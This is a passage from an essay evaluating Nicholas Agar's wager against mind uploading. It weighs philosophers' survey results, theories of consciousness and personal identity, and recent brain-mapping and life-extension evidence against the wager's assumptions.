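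The section on copying deals with making the upload and leaving the brain intact, which avoids the wager because nobody risks death. In the 2011 version, Agar objects that people who stay biological could not live safely alongside uploads. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, had argued that a democracy could treat all persons equally whatever their powers. Agar thinks this might work while the gap in powers is moderate and steady, but not if uploads improve exponentially and everyone else stays the same. That may be a reason to restrict the technology, but it is a weak reason for any one person to refuse it, because refusing gives them almost no protection if others go ahead.

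### Hauskeller's complaint

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, reviewing Agar's 2010 book, called the idea of uploading "ludicrous" but also criticized Agar's wager against it. He objected that refusing to upload is not the safe bet Agar takes it to be, because people who refuse will die anyway, and the point of uploading is to escape death. Agar's answer is that other ways of extending life will exist by the time uploading is possible, which Hauskeller found "curiously techno-optimistic".

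Danaher defended Agar in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that Agar is fairly doubtful about longevity escape velocity in later chapters of the book. Agar thinks only that it is more likely than the combination of strong AI and apparently successful uploading.

This answers the charge of optimism, but the wager still has a problem. Suppose that over the next century LEV has a 10 percent chance of arriving and uploading has a 2 percent chance, and that the two are independent. LEV is then five times as likely, but 90 percent of the futures in which someone can upload have no LEV, and refusing in those futures means an ordinary death. Agar needs the technologies to be linked, so that any society able to upload people would almost certainly have reached LEV already. His point that uploading requires a complete science of the brain partly supports this, but knowing exactly how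 neurons compute would not show doctors how to repair arteries. If the link is weak, refusing is worth much less to most of the people who will face the choice.

### What philosophers expect

Agar could only guess what a poll of philosophers would show. In late 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, polled philosophers on a hundred questions. *Survey questions* lists one as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54 percent accepted or leaned towards "death", and about 27 percent "survival". *Survey Results* covers 1,785 respondents, 23 percent of the target group, but typically only about 1,100 of them saw each of the more specialised questions, including this one.

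Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness in the same survey, with about a third of respondents favoring it. Agar was therefore roughly right that it leads, but "dominant ideology" was too strong. He also did not need to argue as if most experts thought uploading was safe.

The survey did not ask people why they chose death, but their answers about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter give a clue. In that case, 40 percent chose death and 35 percent survival. The rebuilt person has an ordinary living brain, so doubts about whether computers can be conscious cannot explain that 40 percent. Those doubts may explain much of the 14-point difference between uploading and the teletransporter, although the two questions did not go to exactly the same people. If this is right, many philosophers who expect an upload to be death would still expect it even if Searle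 were wrong.

A person who deferred to the philosophers who took a side in the poll would put their chance of surviving an upload at about one in three. They should then upload only if success would be worth more than about three times as much as refusing, compared with 1.25 times using Agar's figure of 20 percent for the risk of death. The poll is six years old, and a share of votes is not a probability, but the result is a reason to raise the estimated chance of death.

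### Whether an upload would be conscious

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has since argued for Searle's side of the dispute on different grounds. Searle also thought consciousness was biological. In a passage that Blackford and Broderick include in their introductory material, he lists it with growth, reproduction and digestion. But he based his argument on the Chinese Room and did not say which of the brain's powers a program lacks.

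In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025), Seth argues that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of, whereas the same program can run on many different computers. He also thinks that the brain's basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body so that it stays alive, and that conscious experience grows out of this task, which reaches down to the metabolism of single cells. A computer running a model of a brain does not keep anything alive, and adding detail to the model would not make it conscious if consciousness is not a kind of computation.

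Seth's case depends partly on how the science turns out, and he does not present it as proof. But anyone who finds it plausible should raise their estimate of the probability that an upload would be unconscious, even if they were never convinced by the Chinese Room. On Seth's view, that probability also depends on the uploading method. Loading a scan into an ordinary computer seems most likely to produce an unconscious upload. Replacement parts that worked more like living cells might avoid the objection, but they would lack some of the speed Kurzweil wants from electronics.

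A functionalist can accept most of Seth's biology. If regulating a body matters because of what it contributes to the rest of the system, a simulation could include a body to regulate, with whatever chemistry turned out to be relevant. On this view, conscious uploads remain possible but are harder to build, which leaves more time for life extension to be developed first.

In a master's thesis at Massey University, *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Brown (2024) defends a more ambitious functionalism. Brown draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that consciousness is closely tied to organisms' need to communicate their internal states, which requires a first-person point of view. If so, a computer with the right organisation could have such a point of view too. This argument is unlikely to persuade Agar, who already expects uploads to report their inner states fluently whether or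 not they feel anything.

In "Agnosticism about artificial consciousness" (2025), the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland argues that we lack the evidence for a verdict either way on whether machines can be conscious. Everything we know about consciousness, he argues, comes from studying living organisms, and that evidence cannot show whether their biology is essential or incidental. His view is consistent with Agar's claim that ordinary experiments will not settle the matter, but it supplies no probability, not even 50 percent. If someone considers any risk of death from 10 to 90 percent plausible, the value at which a successful upload breaks even ranges from 1.11 to 10 times the value of refusing. The wager would then give no answer for most people's valuations of a successful upload.

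### Whether the upload would be you

Functionalism is a theory about which systems have minds, not whose minds they have. Chalmers shows how different these questions are with two arguments that both assume uploads are conscious.

The pessimistic argument starts with a scanner that copies a man called Dave without harming him. Afterwards there are two people, and the one in the computer does not seem to be Dave, who is still in his own body. Destroying Dave's brain during the scan would make no difference to the copy. So the copy would not be Dave in that case either, and Dave would be dead.

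The optimistic argument starts with a surgeon who replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with parts that do the same job. Dave presumably survives the first month. No later month seems to differ in any way that matters, so he should still be alive after a hundred months. If he can survive a slow replacement, it is hard to see why he could not survive a fast one.

Chalmers has more confidence in gradual uploading than in destructive uploading. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, in another chapter of the 2014 collection, are pessimistic about both because they think exactly the same problems arise when the replacement is gradual. If they are right, even a convinced functionalist should expect a high chance of death from uploading, and doing it slowly would not reduce that chance.

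Brown prefers the "closest continuer" theory, on which a later person is you if they are linked to you closely enough and nobody else is linked more closely. Applied to the wager, the theory oddly implies that the upload is not you while your brain survives, but becomes you when the brain is destroyed, which is the step that makes uploading dangerous. This will not reassure people who think their survival cannot depend on what happens to somebody else.

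Mark Walker, whom Agar thanks in the 2011 paper, takes a different approach in an article in the same issue of the journal. He compares a person to a type that can have several instances, as a novel has many copies. Uploading loses the instance but preserves the type, and Walker argues that even the instance might reasonably accept this loss. His argument changes the value a person might assign to leaving a conscious successor. Suppose refusing is worth 100, surviving as an upload is worth 150, and the chance of surviving is 50 percent. If the person doesn't survive, the upload is a conscious successor. If the successor's life is worth nothing to the person deciding, uploading has an expected value of 75. If it is worth 60 to them, the expected value is 105, and they should upload.

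In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) cares only whether the upload's experiences would be his own, so a successor would not console him. He argues that no one has a theory of what makes an experience belong to one person rather than another, which makes uploading "a shot in the dark". He still concludes that the dying patient in his example should probably accept because the patient has nothing to lose, and Agar makes the same exception.

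### Whether life extension will come first

When *Intelligence Unbound* appeared, one contributor, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, expected uploading within a few decades. Researchers have since mapped much more brain tissue. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections, and recordings of activity from about 75,000 of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how each cell behaves, which an emulation would need, and on Seth's view it leaves out even more.

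A 2025 survey asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that someone could emulate a whole brain from preserved tissue. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports a median answer of around 40 percent, with wide disagreement. The median estimate for the arrival of the first human emulation was about 2125. The 40 percent estimate concerns whether the procedure would work technically. The risk of technical failure adds to the philosophical risks, and the estimate is not evidence that the patient would survive.

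Life extension does not look close to longevity escape velocity either. José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Earlier in the twentieth century, each year's newborns could expect to live about five and a half months longer than the previous year's. The forecast gains for the later generations are roughly half to two-thirds of that, and no generation in the study reaches an average of 100. Escape velocity would require the remaining life expectancy of people already alive to rise by more than a year every year. The study measures life expectancy from birth instead, but it shows gains slowing when they would need to speed up. Forecasts based on past death rates cannot account for new kinds of therapy, some of which are beginning to reach patients. In January 2026 US regulators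 cleared Life Biosciences to test partial reprogramming, which aims to return cells to a younger state, but the trial is for people with diseases of the optic nerve, which is a long way from treating a whole ageing body.

The evidence supports Agar's view that uploading is a long way off, but not his view that LEV will come first. A thousand healthy years would still be worth as much, but a person who refuses to upload is less certain to get them.

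Waiting could also reduce the chance that an upload succeeds. In his introduction to the 2014 collection, Broderick suggests that dementia or a slow death might destroy too many brain cells for a scan to recover the person, so an earlier scan would be more reliable. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease might have to choose between uploading while still fairly well and waiting for a cure, risking having too little left to upload.

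Most people alive today will probably die before either technology arrives. The closest they can come to uploading is to have their brains preserved after death, in the hope that someone will emulate them later. According to the LessWrong post that discussed Agar's paper, real uploads were likely to be either posthumous, like these, or non-destructive. A person who is already dead loses no years of life if the upload fails, so the break-even probability falls to zero and the wager gives no reason to refuse. The only remaining cost is the preservation fee. If the neuroscientists' 40 percent and the philosophers' one in three are taken at face value, the fee would buy about a 13 percent chance of survival, before allowing for the possibility that nobody ever carries out the emulation.
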